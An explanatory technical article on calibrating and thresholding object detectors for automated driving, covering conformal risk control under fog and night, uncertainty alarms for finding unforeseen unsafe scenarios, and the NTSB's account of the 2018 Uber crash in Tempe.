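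The choice of bins also affects the result. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020), which introduced D-ECE, used 20 bins for the score alone. When it included each box's position and size, it used five bins per dimension, or 3,125 cells. Beemelmanns and colleagues used 25 bins, and also computed a version of the location-aware error without bins, comparing each score with the quality of its detection. For the camera with class-wise isotonic regression on familiar data, this raised the error from 22.9% to 28.5%. The binned error is smaller because scores that are too high cancel scores that are too low within the same bin. The bin-free error can overstate miscalibration, because even ideal scores differ from individual outcomes.

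The choice of confidence threshold can change how methods rank. Kuzucu and colleagues compared five detectors on COCO and found that the one with the worst D-ECE at a threshold of 0.3 had the best at 0.7. Averaging over twelve thresholds, as in *Query2Uncertainty*, prevents anyone from choosing the threshold that most favours their method. Those thresholds stop at 0.60 because rare classes have too few detections above it. But the average does not show the calibration error for a specific use. An engineer whose braking function reacts to pedestrians at a score of 0.5 needs the error for pedestrians at that threshold, in the weather the car will drive in.

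## A camera detector's limit on missed objects, at night and in fog

Calibration error does not account for missed objects, whose number depends on the score threshold below which the car's software discards a detection. A lower threshold keeps more real objects but also more false alarms. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) tested a method that chooses the threshold to meet a set limit on misses. The method kept misses within the limit when they set the threshold using labelled images from the same conditions, but at night it produced up to 117 false alarms per image.

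### From a miss budget to a threshold

The method is conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*. Engineers first choose a budget $\alpha$, the share of objects they will accept missing on average. Taylor and colleagues chose 20%. They then run the detector on $n$ calibration images in which people have marked the objects. For image $i$ and threshold $\tau$, the loss $L_i(\tau)$ is the share of marked objects that have no matching detection with a score of at least $\tau$. If an image shows five cars and the detector finds four of them, the loss is 0.2. With $\hat{R}(\tau)$ as the average loss over the calibration images, the engineers use the highest threshold that passes this test:

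$$\hat{\tau} = \max\left\{\tau : \frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha \right\}$$

The second term accounts for the next, unseen image by assigning it the worst possible loss, 1. The rule requires the average loss over all $n+1$ images, including this one, to stay within the budget.

With an allowed miss rate of 20% and 100 calibration images, the losses of all 101 images, including the unseen one, may total at most 20.2. Counting the unseen image as a loss of 1 leaves 19.2 for the calibration images, so their measured miss rate may be at most 19.2%. With 20 calibration images, the maximum is 16%. With four, the total is 1, so the detector may not miss any object in the calibration images. With three, the total is 0.8, which is less than the loss counted for the unseen image, so no threshold passes, however good the detector is.

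The rule needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ images, even if the detector misses nothing. That is 9 images for a 10% budget and 99 for a 1% budget. Rare conditions are therefore the hardest to certify. A company with 10,000 images of clear days and three of freezing fog cannot certify any threshold for freezing fog at either budget.

Real detectors need more calibration images than the minimum. Taylor and colleagues found that 11% to 18% of objects never received a matching box, even when they kept boxes with scores as low as 0.001. At 18%, certifying a 20% budget for missed objects takes at least 40 calibration images, and a 10% budget can't be certified with any number of images.

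### Exchangeability

If the rule yields a threshold, and the calibration images and the next image are exchangeable, then the expected share of missed objects in the next image is at most $\alpha$. Images are exchangeable if every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable, and so are the images in a shuffled pool.

Under exchangeability, the new image is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$ images, so its expected loss is their average loss, which the rule has already kept within the budget. This proof assumes nothing about the network's accuracy. The scores do not have to be calibrated either, because the rule uses only how they rank the boxes.

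The method also requires the most cautious setting to meet the budget on every image. An image with two cars violates this condition if one of them never gets a box, because the loss is then at least 0.5 at every threshold. Engineers could fix this by adding a setting that counts as missing nothing, such as declaring the image unusable and starting the fallback, and using it whenever no threshold passes. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) refines the method but keeps both this condition and exchangeability.

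The guarantee also holds only on average, over both the choice of calibration images and the new images. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents the same theorem. When Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on misses in everyday photographs, the miss rate over 1,000 random splits averaged 9.96%, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, so many splits went slightly over. Every object in an image counts equally, whether it is a pedestrian ten metres ahead or a car parked far down the street, and missing the only pedestrian in one image adds as much loss as missing all 20 cars in another.

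### Fog and night

Taylor and colleagues used YOLOv8x, a published camera detector trained on COCO's everyday photographs, without retraining it. Their baseline is the first step of a method from *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025). They first reproduced the full method on COCO, where shuffling is harmless and exchangeability is plausible. In four full runs, the overall error was between 8.3% and 10.0%, against a limit of 10%.

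For bad weather, they used DAWN, a collection of real traffic photographs. It has 889 images with usable labels: 256 in fog, 187 in rain, 243 in blowing sand and 203 in snow. They repeatedly split the images at random into calibration and test halves, keeping near-duplicates in the same half. For night driving, they used BDD100K, a much larger set of driving images. The budget was 20% throughout.

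| Threshold set on | Tested on | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All DAWN weather together | DAWN fog | 25.1% | – |
| Each kind of DAWN weather | The same weather | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| BDD100K clear days | BDD100K nights | 28–36% | – |
| Each BDD100K night condition | The same condition | Within budget | 43–117 |

With the single DAWN threshold, the miss rate in fog exceeded the budget in 98% of 200 splits. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers the mix of weather as a whole. If the overall miss rate was close to 20%, the other three kinds of weather averaged about 18%, which offset the higher rate in fog.

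Separate thresholds solved the problem in DAWN with a modest increase in false boxes. At night they met the limit only by keeping boxes with very low scores, which left 117 false boxes per image. A vehicle whose software treated them all as obstacles could not drive. Tracking objects from frame to frame, or checking them against lidar, would presumably remove many of the false boxes, but the experiment included neither. A detector trained on night driving would probably also meet the limit with fewer. For this detector, the result is a good reason to exclude night driving from the operational design domain. The limit is also generous, since it lets the detector miss one object in five, and misses in successive frames are unlikely to be independent. A pedestrian in dark clothes who is missed in one frame will often be missed in the next.

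### A proposed price for false alarms

In the baseline, engineers fix the misses and have to accept whatever number of false alarms results. Taylor and colleagues propose that they instead state how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss, a number $\lambda$. Suppose a box has a probability $p$ of being a real object. Keeping it costs $1-p$ false alarms on average, and dropping it costs $\lambda p$. The cheaper choice is to keep the box when

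$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda} .$$

With $\lambda = 10$, the software keeps every box whose estimated probability of being real, $p$, is at least 9.1%. A separate model estimates $p$ from the detector's outputs and needs no weather data. Unlike the baseline, this rule depends on calibration. Taylor and colleagues fitted the model on 21,831 BDD100K images, and its calibration error on other BDD100K images was only 0.11 percentage points. In DAWN's fog images, however, 17% of the boxes with $p$ near 9.1% were real. The model was underconfident there, so the software would discard some boxes that are worth keeping at $\lambda = 10$.

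Much of this is still a plan. The rule for $\lambda$ does not limit misses by itself. Applying conformal risk control to $\lambda$ would restore a limit, but there are no results for that step yet. There are also none for the main comparison of costs with the baseline thresholds or for the test of recalibrating the model separately for fog. The paper describes DAWN as unused for any design choice, but it cites a DAWN result among its reasons for one of the model's inputs, so the planned test on DAWN won't be completely independent of the model's design.

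### Self-aware detectors

An earlier study had already found that misses were the main error under distribution shift. In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) called for a detector that gives calibrated scores, copes with new surroundings and rejects a whole image when its uncertainty is too high. They trained two driving detectors on the nuImages dataset and tested them on 45,000 BDD100K images taken in different cities with different cameras.

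They had chosen the score thresholds on nuImages to balance misses against false detections. That balance did not hold on the new images, where one of the two detectors, a Faster R-CNN, missed 58.1% of objects, while only 13.2% of the detections it kept were false. When the team added artificial blur, noise and bad weather, misses rose to 74.7% and false detections fell slightly, to 12.2%. The detector's location-aware calibration error also fell, from 9.5% to 7.2%, so an engineer watching only that error would have concluded that the detector performed better in the worse conditions.

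Oksuz and colleagues had the detector reject an image if the average score of its three most confident detections fell below a cut-off. They set the cut-off using ordinary images with the labelled objects blacked out, so they needed no unfamiliar images. The two driving detectors rejected 88% and 78% of images that contained no road users, such as photographs of wildlife and house numbers, and accepted about 95% of ordinary driving images. Rejecting an image with no road users is much easier than noticing one missing object. An image of a street with three clearly visible cars and one pedestrian lost in glare would be accepted, because the three cars supply the confident detections.

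### A threshold for every condition

Developers could address the failure in fog by setting a separate threshold for it. Taylor and colleagues' results support this approach for conditions developers have identified, but the car must know which condition it is in. Their attempts to recognise the weather from the camera image did not reliably identify fog. The images used to set the threshold must also resemble those the car will encounter. A threshold set in light mist has no guarantee in thick fog, even if both are labelled "fog".

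An unknown condition has no label and no calibration images, so $n = 0$ and the rule accepts no threshold. In practice, the car would use the threshold of whichever known condition it appeared to be in. A developer could instead use the most cautious of the known thresholds everywhere, which Angelopoulos and colleagues prove keeps the risk within budget for every condition on the list. But the detector would then be as cautious on a clear day as at night, and a condition worse than any on the list would still have no guarantee.

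Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested what happens when a threshold set under one condition is used under another. They worked with LiDAR detectors and limited the opposite error, the share of wrong detections among those the software accepts. When they counted each frame as independent evidence, the limit sometimes failed after a move from near to far objects, from clear weather to rain, or between two separately trained detectors. Thresholds that still met the limit rejected most of the correct detections. In rain, the usual measure of how well uncertainty separates right from wrong detections did not get worse, so checking it would not have revealed that the threshold had failed.

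Frames from one drive are not independent, though. A hundred frames of the same foggy street are closer to one example of fog than to a hundred. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, neither of their two public datasets had enough recordings to show whether any of their target limits was met. Their method also gives a stronger assurance than an average, because the limit must hold with a stated probability. For a 10% limit at 95% confidence, that requires at least 29 independent recordings with no wrong detections, since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05.

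### Guarantees when conditions change

Angelopoulos and colleagues show how the guarantee weakens under distribution shift. The limit on expected loss rises by the total variation distance between the distribution of each calibration image and that of the new image, summed over the calibration images. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Almost any photograph shows whether it was taken on a clear day or in thick fog, so the distance between those two distributions is close to 1. Summing it over a set of clear-day calibration images puts the limit for a foggy image above 100%, which any detector would meet.

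If engineers know how the mix of conditions will change, they can reweight the calibration images. Each image gets a weight $w_i$, the ratio of how common such images will be in use to how common they are in the calibration set. With $w$ as the weight of the new image, the test becomes

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i L_i(\tau) + w}{\sum_i w_i + w} \le \alpha .$$

Suppose 5 of 100 calibration images show fog and the car will spend half its time in fog. Each foggy image gets a weight of 10 and each clear one about 0.53. For a new foggy image, the weighted miss rate may then be at most 12%, instead of the 19.2% allowed without weights. If the car will drive only in fog, the clear images get no weight and the limit falls to 4%, the same as the original rule gives for five images. Reweighting can make better use of a few examples of a condition, but it can't be used when the calibration set has none, because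 calculating the weight would require dividing by zero.

Recent extensions still depend on this knowledge. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) covers distribution shift but assumes the weights are known. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) avoids the need for new labels by adjusting a safety predictor while it runs, so that its predictions on unfamiliar images become more decisive. This reduced false positives under shift in simulations and on small physical race cars. However, more decisive predictions can still be wrong, and the cars ran on a track, which is much simpler than a city street.

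Another approach makes almost no assumptions about the shift and instead raises an alarm once losses exceed the budget. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) treats monitoring as a series of bets that the risk is too high. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and after each image multiplies it by $1 + b(L - \alpha)$, where $L$ is the loss on that image, $\alpha$ the budget and $b$ the size of the bet. It raises the alarm when the stake reaches 20, which has at most a 5% chance of ever happening while the expected loss stays within the budget. With $b = 1$ and a 20% budget, the alarm would go off after 21 images at a steady loss of 36%, the worst of the night-time figures, and after 62 images at a steady 25%.

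To calculate $L$, however, the monitor needs a complete list of the objects that were there. A car that has just failed to detect a pedestrian does not have a complete list, so the missing information has to come from another sensor or from people who label the recordings afterwards.

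## Using a perception system's uncertainty to find unknown unsafe scenarios

Several research groups have proposed using a perception system's uncertainty to look for scenarios nobody foresaw, since a car can record that uncertainty but can't count the objects it has failed to detect. The car saves a recording whenever the uncertainty passes a threshold, and engineers examine it. If the scenario proves hazardous, it moves from Area 3 of ISO 21448 to Area 2. This works only if uncertainty is high in the scenarios the system handles badly. Tests suggest that it often is, but the exceptions include some of the most dangerous cases.

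### PeSOTIF and SOTIF entropy

In 2022 a group at Tsinghua University released PeSOTIF, a collection of 1,126 images of unusual traffic. The images come from the group's own experiments with rain and lighting, from accident videos and from existing datasets. They include scenes with low sun, construction dust, overturned cars and people lying on the ground. Experienced drivers marked as "key objects" those that these conditions might make hard to recognise. The average image has 2.27 key objects and 2.47 ordinary ones.

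The group also proposed a measure of uncertainty, SOTIF entropy, which they computed with an ensemble of five YOLOv5 camera detectors:

1. Match the boxes that the five networks draw around the same object, and average the networks' scores for each of the 11 object classes. Call the average for class $c$ $p_c$.
2. Treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question and add up the entropies, which are 0 when $p_c$ is 0 or 1 and largest when it is 0.5:

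$$H^* = -\sum_{c=1}^{11} \bigl[\,p_c \log p_c + (1-p_c)\log(1-p_c)\,\bigr]$$

3. Increase the result by 10% for each network that missed the object. If $d$ of the five networks found it,

$$H = H^*\,[\,1 + 0.1\,(5-d)\,].$$

4. Issue a warning if $H$ exceeds a threshold.

One of the group's test cases was a street cleaner who looked much like a traffic cone because he was sitting on the ground in a striped uniform. Suppose the average scores are 0.5 for "person", 0.4 for "traffic cone" and 0 for everything else. With natural logarithms, $H^*$ is 0.69 + 0.67 = 1.37 after rounding. If only three networks detected the cleaner, $H$ is 1.64, above the group's preferred threshold of 1.0. A pedestrian whom all five networks detect, with an average score of 0.95, has an entropy of 0.20 and causes no warning. The entropy is also 0.20, and there is again no warning, if all five networks classify the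 cleaner as a cone with a score of 0.95.

At a threshold of 1.0, the system warned about 90.0% of the objects that deserved a warning, and 10.8% of its warnings were false. At 1.2, it warned about only 53.7% of those objects, and 9.4% of its warnings were false. The group chose the threshold by looking at these same results, so a system tuned on other data could easily do worse. The system gave a larger share of the deserved warnings for unusual objects (96.5%) than for bad weather and lighting (89.5%).

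These figures compare objects within difficult images. They don't measure how well entropy would pick out a difficult image from a day of ordinary driving, where false warnings would be a much bigger problem. About half the labelled objects in PeSOTIF are key objects, so the published figures correspond to false warnings for roughly 10% of ordinary objects. If only one object in a hundred were difficult, 10,000 objects would produce 90 correct warnings and 990 false ones.

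The ensemble also missed many objects, with an average recall of only 28.7% across the classes. An object that none of the five networks detects has no entropy, so the 90% presumably covers only objects that at least one network detected.

In *SOTIF Entropy*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2022) passed the measure to the car's decision-making software, together with an estimate of collision risk. They report that this reduced risk in real time in hardware-in-the-loop tests, which connect real computing hardware to simulated surroundings.

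### Dropout in fog, snow, glare and rain

Members of the same group had tried a related idea in 2021, in the journal *Automotive Innovation*. They ran one detector, YOLOv3, 20 times on each image with dropout, and used the variation between runs to correct its confidence scores. If the original score is $y$ and the object appears in $M$ of the 20 runs, the corrected score is

$$y' = \frac{M}{20}\,k\,y ,$$

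with an upper limit of 1. The factor $k$ is larger the closer the original detection lies to the average of the runs. One image showed a truck carrying an elephant, which the detector found in only 3 of the 20 runs. With $k = 1$, a score of 0.90 for that truck would fall to 0.135, far below the 0.5 at which the group suggested a warning.

The test of the correction used 297 images (22 in fog, 32 in snow, 103 in glare and 140 in rain) with 2,045 labelled objects in four classes. In most combinations of weather and class, the correction brought the average score closer to the actual accuracy, but for cyclists in fog and in glare it moved the score further away. Some conditions had so few images that neither result is very reliable.

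The group's comparison of three similar street scenes is more revealing. The boxes varied more between runs in the dark scene than in the sunny one, as they should. The third scene was the worst, with so much water on the windscreen that the detector found none of the cars. With no boxes to compare between runs, the method could not flag the scene. The detector also missed an overturned truck and an overturned motorcycle. The method ignored objects that appeared only in the dropout runs, which might have been a useful sign that the original run had missed something.

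### REDOUBT and the four combinations

Entropy and dropout both examine the software's output. Another possible sign of trouble is an input unlike anything in the training data. Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *REDOUBT*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, check both for a motion planner, the software that chooses the car's path. They treat only one of the four combinations as safe:

| Input | Decision | Verdict | Example |
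|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Certain | Safe | Driving straight across a junction |
| Familiar | Uncertain | Unsafe | Turning left in dense traffic |
| Unfamiliar | Certain | Unsafe | An unprotected turn of a kind absent from training |
| Unfamiliar | Uncertain | Unsafe | Crossing a drop-off area and leaving the drivable surface |

An alarm based only on uncertainty would miss cases in the third row, where the planner is confident about what to do in a situation that is new to it. A check on the input alone would miss cases in the second row.

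To measure familiarity, Wang and colleagues take the planner's internal representation of a scene, $z$, and estimate its probability density $p(z)$ with a model fitted to familiar scenes. They combine this with $E_p$, which reflects the planner's confidence in its candidate paths:

$$E_{\text{familiar}} = \lambda \log p(z) + (1-\lambda)\,E_p .$$

A separate network estimates the risk that the chosen path will cause a collision or leave the drivable area. It learns from how close planned paths come to obstacles and road edges, so it needs no recorded collisions. These risk estimates are also combined with $E_p$.

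The team used nuPlan, a collection of recorded driving with 73 labelled scenario types. They treated the more common half of the types, which make up 95% of the data, as familiar and trained four published planners only on those. The test set had up to 500 scenes of each type, so rare types made up a far larger share of it than they do on the road.

In closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions affect what happens next and other road users react to it, REDOUBT caught 90.5% of potentially unsafe scenes on average, compared with 55.3% and 65.7% for two simpler methods. However, "potentially unsafe" includes every unfamiliar scene, even those the planner handled without trouble. Wang and colleagues also don't report how many false alarms REDOUBT raised, which matters because a system that always raised the alarm would catch 100%.

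Their separate tests suggest that there were many. The familiarity check, when set to accept 95% of familiar scenes, also accepts 61% of unfamiliar ones. The risk check, when set to catch 95% of the collisions for which the car is at fault, also raises the alarm in 58% of scenes without such a collision. Both checks did better than the older methods they were compared with, but either would create a lot of work for the people reviewing its alarms.

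The critical combination, unfamiliar input with a confident decision, contributes 10.7 percentage points to the 90.5%. For this calculation, however, the team defined it as unfamiliar scenes in which the planner committed no violation, so the figure doesn't measure how often REDOUBT catches a planner that is confidently wrong. Unfamiliar scenes with a violation contribute 78.6 points, and familiar scenes with a violation only 1.2. Read literally, this means the planners failed in most of the unfamiliar scenes. That failure rate seems very high, so the categories may partly reflect which alarm went off.

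### Confident mistakes and independent signals

The main objection to all these alarms is that they depend on the model's calibration, and an overconfident network has low entropy even when it is wrong. An ensemble helps if its members make different mistakes, but networks trained on the same images can make the same ones. REDOUBT partly shares this problem because its familiarity score includes $E_p$, so a planner that is very confident in a strange scene makes the scene look more familiar. Including $E_p$ improved the average results, but those averages don't show its effect in the critical combination.

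One alternative is to use signals that don't depend on the model's confidence, such as input density. In density-aware calibration, density helped in a new city but not in fog. Density also depends on what reaches the model. REDOUBT's planners receive the true positions of objects and lanes from nuPlan, but in a real car, the planner's input would omit any pedestrian the detector missed, so a dangerous scene could look like an empty street.

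Disagreement between sensors is a more independent signal. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a test-vehicle demonstration in which a camera model classified a poster of a truck as a truck, while a LiDAR model found no vehicle there. The system recorded the scene for retraining. An entropy alarm would have missed this mistake if the camera model was confident.

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, measured how often such disagreement occurs. They ran a camera detector and a LiDAR detector separately on nuScenes recordings and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures and assumes that the two detectors miss objects independently.

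| Distance | Found by both | Found by one | Missed by both | Missed by both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 70.9% | 23.9% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| 10–30 m | 46.2% | 34.1% | 19.7% | 5.6% |
| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 34.6% | 35.2% | 6.9% |
| Over 50 m | 19.1% | 22.6% | 58.3% | 3.7% |
| All | 37.8% | 31.0% | 31.2% | 5.1% |

Disagreement between the detectors reveals half of the objects that at least one of them missed. Both detectors missed the other half, which is 31.2% of all objects, so these cause no disagreement. For bicycles, both detectors missed 46%. Disagreement is also very common in ordinary driving. The recordings contain about 31 labelled objects per frame, so an average frame has nearly ten that only one detector found. Engineers would have to filter these heavily before reviewing any.

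The last column shows how disagreement between the sensors could mislead someone estimating what remains unknown. The camera found 63% of the objects that the LiDAR found but only 22% of those the LiDAR missed, because small, distant and hidden objects are hard for both sensors. Had the camera found 63% of both groups, only 5.1% of all objects would have escaped both sensors. An engineer who assumed independence and used the disagreement to estimate how many objects both sensors missed would underestimate the number by a factor of six. Many of these objects are far away and may not matter to the car, but the estimate is also too low within 10 m.

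Another approach is to detect missed objects directly. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a LiDAR detector's internal activations over successive frames, based on the idea that failures often develop gradually, for instance as an object moves out of view. On nuScenes, it recognised failures better than an otherwise matched monitor that used one frame at a time. It doesn't need the detector to report a box or a score, but its evidence comes from the same network, so it is less independent than a second sensor.

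### Later tests in recorded and simulated driving

More recent work has tested whether such alarms predict dangerous driving. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied planners that turn sensor data directly into a path. It compared how well different risk scores separated plans that would bring the car within a metre of another road user from plans that would not. The comparison used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad plan gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50%.

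On nuScenes recordings with the UniAD planner, the variation between dropout runs scored 64% and an ensemble of five networks scored 82%. Most of the ensemble's score came from a simple check for overlap between the planned path and the predicted paths of other road users, which scored 79% with one network. With the VAD planner, the ensemble scored slightly lower than this check. A monitor trained to recognise collisions scored 90% with UniAD, but at a threshold that caught half of the collisions, 37% of its alarms were false.

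Xiong and colleagues also tested the monitor in a closed-loop simulator. Making the car brake to a standstill after an alarm cut its collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. However, the scenarios were all designed to be dangerous, so the test provides little evidence of how often the car would stop unnecessarily on an ordinary journey. The monitor had also learned from examples of colliding plans, so it may work less well for kinds of collision that those examples don't include.

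General measures of uncertainty have had weaker effects on driving. In *Centaur* (2025), the best measure identified 62.8% of the cases in which a planner failed completely. Switching to a fallback whenever uncertainty was high lowered the overall driving score, whichever measure was used. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a gain of only 1.7% in the CARLA driving simulator from a simple rule that used uncertainty.

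An alarm that is too unreliable to control the brakes can still be useful for discovering scenarios. A false alarm during that search wastes a reviewer's time, whereas in traffic it might cause a rear-end collision.

### From a flagged scene to a new triggering condition

After a scene is flagged, someone still has to work out what was unusual about it. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2021) tested this step with LiDAR recordings, mostly from European highways. Experts first listed the conditions they expected to make the detector miss objects, such as occlusion and reflection, and connected them in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which factors influence which. The team estimated the network's probabilities from 80% of the data, then looked for surprises in the rest.

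For each object in a test scene, they calculated what share of the training examples had an outcome at least as improbable. They counted an object as surprising if that share was 5% or less, and flagged a scene if more than 5% of its objects were surprising. The method doesn't use confidence scores, so a detector's overconfidence can't prevent a scene from being flagged. It does require people to label the objects actually present in the scene.

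The method flagged an average of 3.7% of the test scenes. The experts then studied 62 scenes with surprising results for missed objects and found a possible new triggering condition in 33 of them. Their suggestions included dense traffic (20 scenes), vehicle dimensions (20) and cars loaded on a trailer (5). They also found labelling errors in 8 scenes. When the team added traffic density to the network, the number of surprising scenes fell by about 25%. Adding whether vehicles were parked or moving increased the number by 29%, so the team rejected that suggestion.

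Dense traffic is common, but it was missing from the experts' original list. The cars on a trailer are closer to what people usually mean by an unforeseen scenario. The experts reviewed only flagged scenes, so the study doesn't show how many new conditions they would have found in the same number of randomly chosen scenes. Adee and colleagues also acknowledge that repeating the process doesn't prove that the resulting list is complete.

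To estimate how many hazardous scenes an alarm based on the perception system's uncertainty has missed, engineers need to know what share of them it flags. Suppose they confirm 100 hazardous scenes among those the alarm flagged in a fleet's recordings. If the alarm flags 90% of hazardous scenes, it missed about 11. If it flags 40%, it missed 150. Engineers can measure this rate only on scenes that somebody has already recognised as hazardous, and it may well be lower for the ones nobody has thought of.

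## Two investigations: Uber in Tempe and Tesla in poor visibility

A sign of uncertainty is useful only if the car acts on it. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test car tracked a pedestrian for 5.6 seconds and reclassified her several times, then struck and killed her without braking for her. Since October 2024, the US road safety regulator has been investigating crashes in which glare, fog or dust impaired a Tesla's cameras and the driving software either did not detect this or warned the driver too late. Both investigations document how the cars behaved at the limits of their perception. Neither measured statistical calibration, so neither can show that a confidence score was too high.

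### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own ADS, which used lidar, radar and cameras. An employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) on a lit street, along a route Uber had mapped in advance. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the sequence of events from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

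| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | – |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | – |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | – |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | – |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | – |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | – |
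| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | – |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency, holds back from braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |

The car slowed slightly before the alert because it was approaching a right turn at the next junction, not because of the woman.

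The software predicted where an object would go by combining its earlier positions with a "goal" that depended on its label. For a vehicle in a lane, for instance, the goal was to continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and usually treated the object as stationary. If the label lasted until the next update, the software predicted that the object would travel along the lane beside the car's. Until the last second and a half, neither prediction put the woman in the car's path, although she was walking into it.

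She was about 3 m from the median when the radar first detected her, which, given the road's dimensions, was roughly 9 m from the middle of the car's lane. She must therefore have moved sideways at about 1.6 m/s. A few stored positions should have been enough to show that she was crossing.

The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It might still have predicted from her speed that she would cross, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

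### Why the changing labels did not slow the car

Repeated relabelling is a sign of uncertainty, much like the variation between dropout runs in the Tsinghua group's experiments. A cautious design might slow the car for any object near its path that it can't classify. Uber's software instead treated the woman as less of a threat when its classification was less certain. Each new label erased the evidence that she was moving. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", which meant unknown, and considered them possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's way.

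Better calibration would probably not have changed this. According to the NTSB, the system predicted an object's path from its label and tracking history. A calibrated score of 0.5 for "bicycle", meaning that the classifier was right in half of such cases, would therefore have led to the same predicted path as an overconfident 0.95. The timeline doesn't include confidence scores, and they may well have been low throughout.

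Slowing down at every change of label could make the car slow unnecessarily, because labels may change just as often around parked cars and bushes. Keeping an object's earlier positions when its label changes avoids that problem. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep those positions and to include crossing the road as a possible goal for a pedestrian anywhere.

### The delay before braking

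The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car could no longer steer around what the software had classified as a bicycle. Uber defined an emergency as one requiring a deceleration above 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration (jerk) faster than 5 m/s³. The software then delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay, called action suppression, because a false alarm could otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently.

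After the one-second delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, even if harder braking would have made the impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert came when the car was less than 4 m from the woman.

Calculations from the NTSB's figures suggest that removing the delay would not have prevented the collision. The car had about 22 m left when the emergency began. With the jerk limit of 5 m/s³, braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 m if the brakes had taken full effect instantly, but real brakes take time to build up force.

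The more serious error came earlier, 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software predicted that the "bicycle" would stay in the next lane. The car was then about 47 m away and, within its original limits, needed about 42 m to stop. A correct prediction at that moment could have prevented the crash without any emergency braking.

### The operator and the Volvo's own brakes

Uber relied on the operator to deal with whatever the software could not. She was streaming a television show, according to her phone's records, and had looked down 23 times in roughly the three minutes before the crash. Her last look down began about 6 seconds before impact and ended about 1 second before it. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian.

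The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact, and it named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against automation complacency, as well as the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had used two people per car until autumn 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person. It had a camera pointing at the operator but seldom reviewed the recordings.

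The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking were also switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to both companies, the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its automatic braking on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. However, the simulations assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the maximum speed at which Volvo's system was designed to handle pedestrians.

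Uber also simulated the crash using software from September 2018. In the simulation, the car recognised the pedestrian at 88 m and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed the Tempe scenario, but much weaker evidence about other scenarios, because the engineers already knew what they had to fix.

### How unforeseen was the Tempe crash?

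The NTSB states that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". In the terms of ISO 21448, which came later, this appears to be an unknown unsafe scenario caused by an incomplete specification. Uber's testing record gave little warning of it. The company had logged 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016. Another vehicle struck the test car in 33 of them, and none of them involved the test car hitting a pedestrian.

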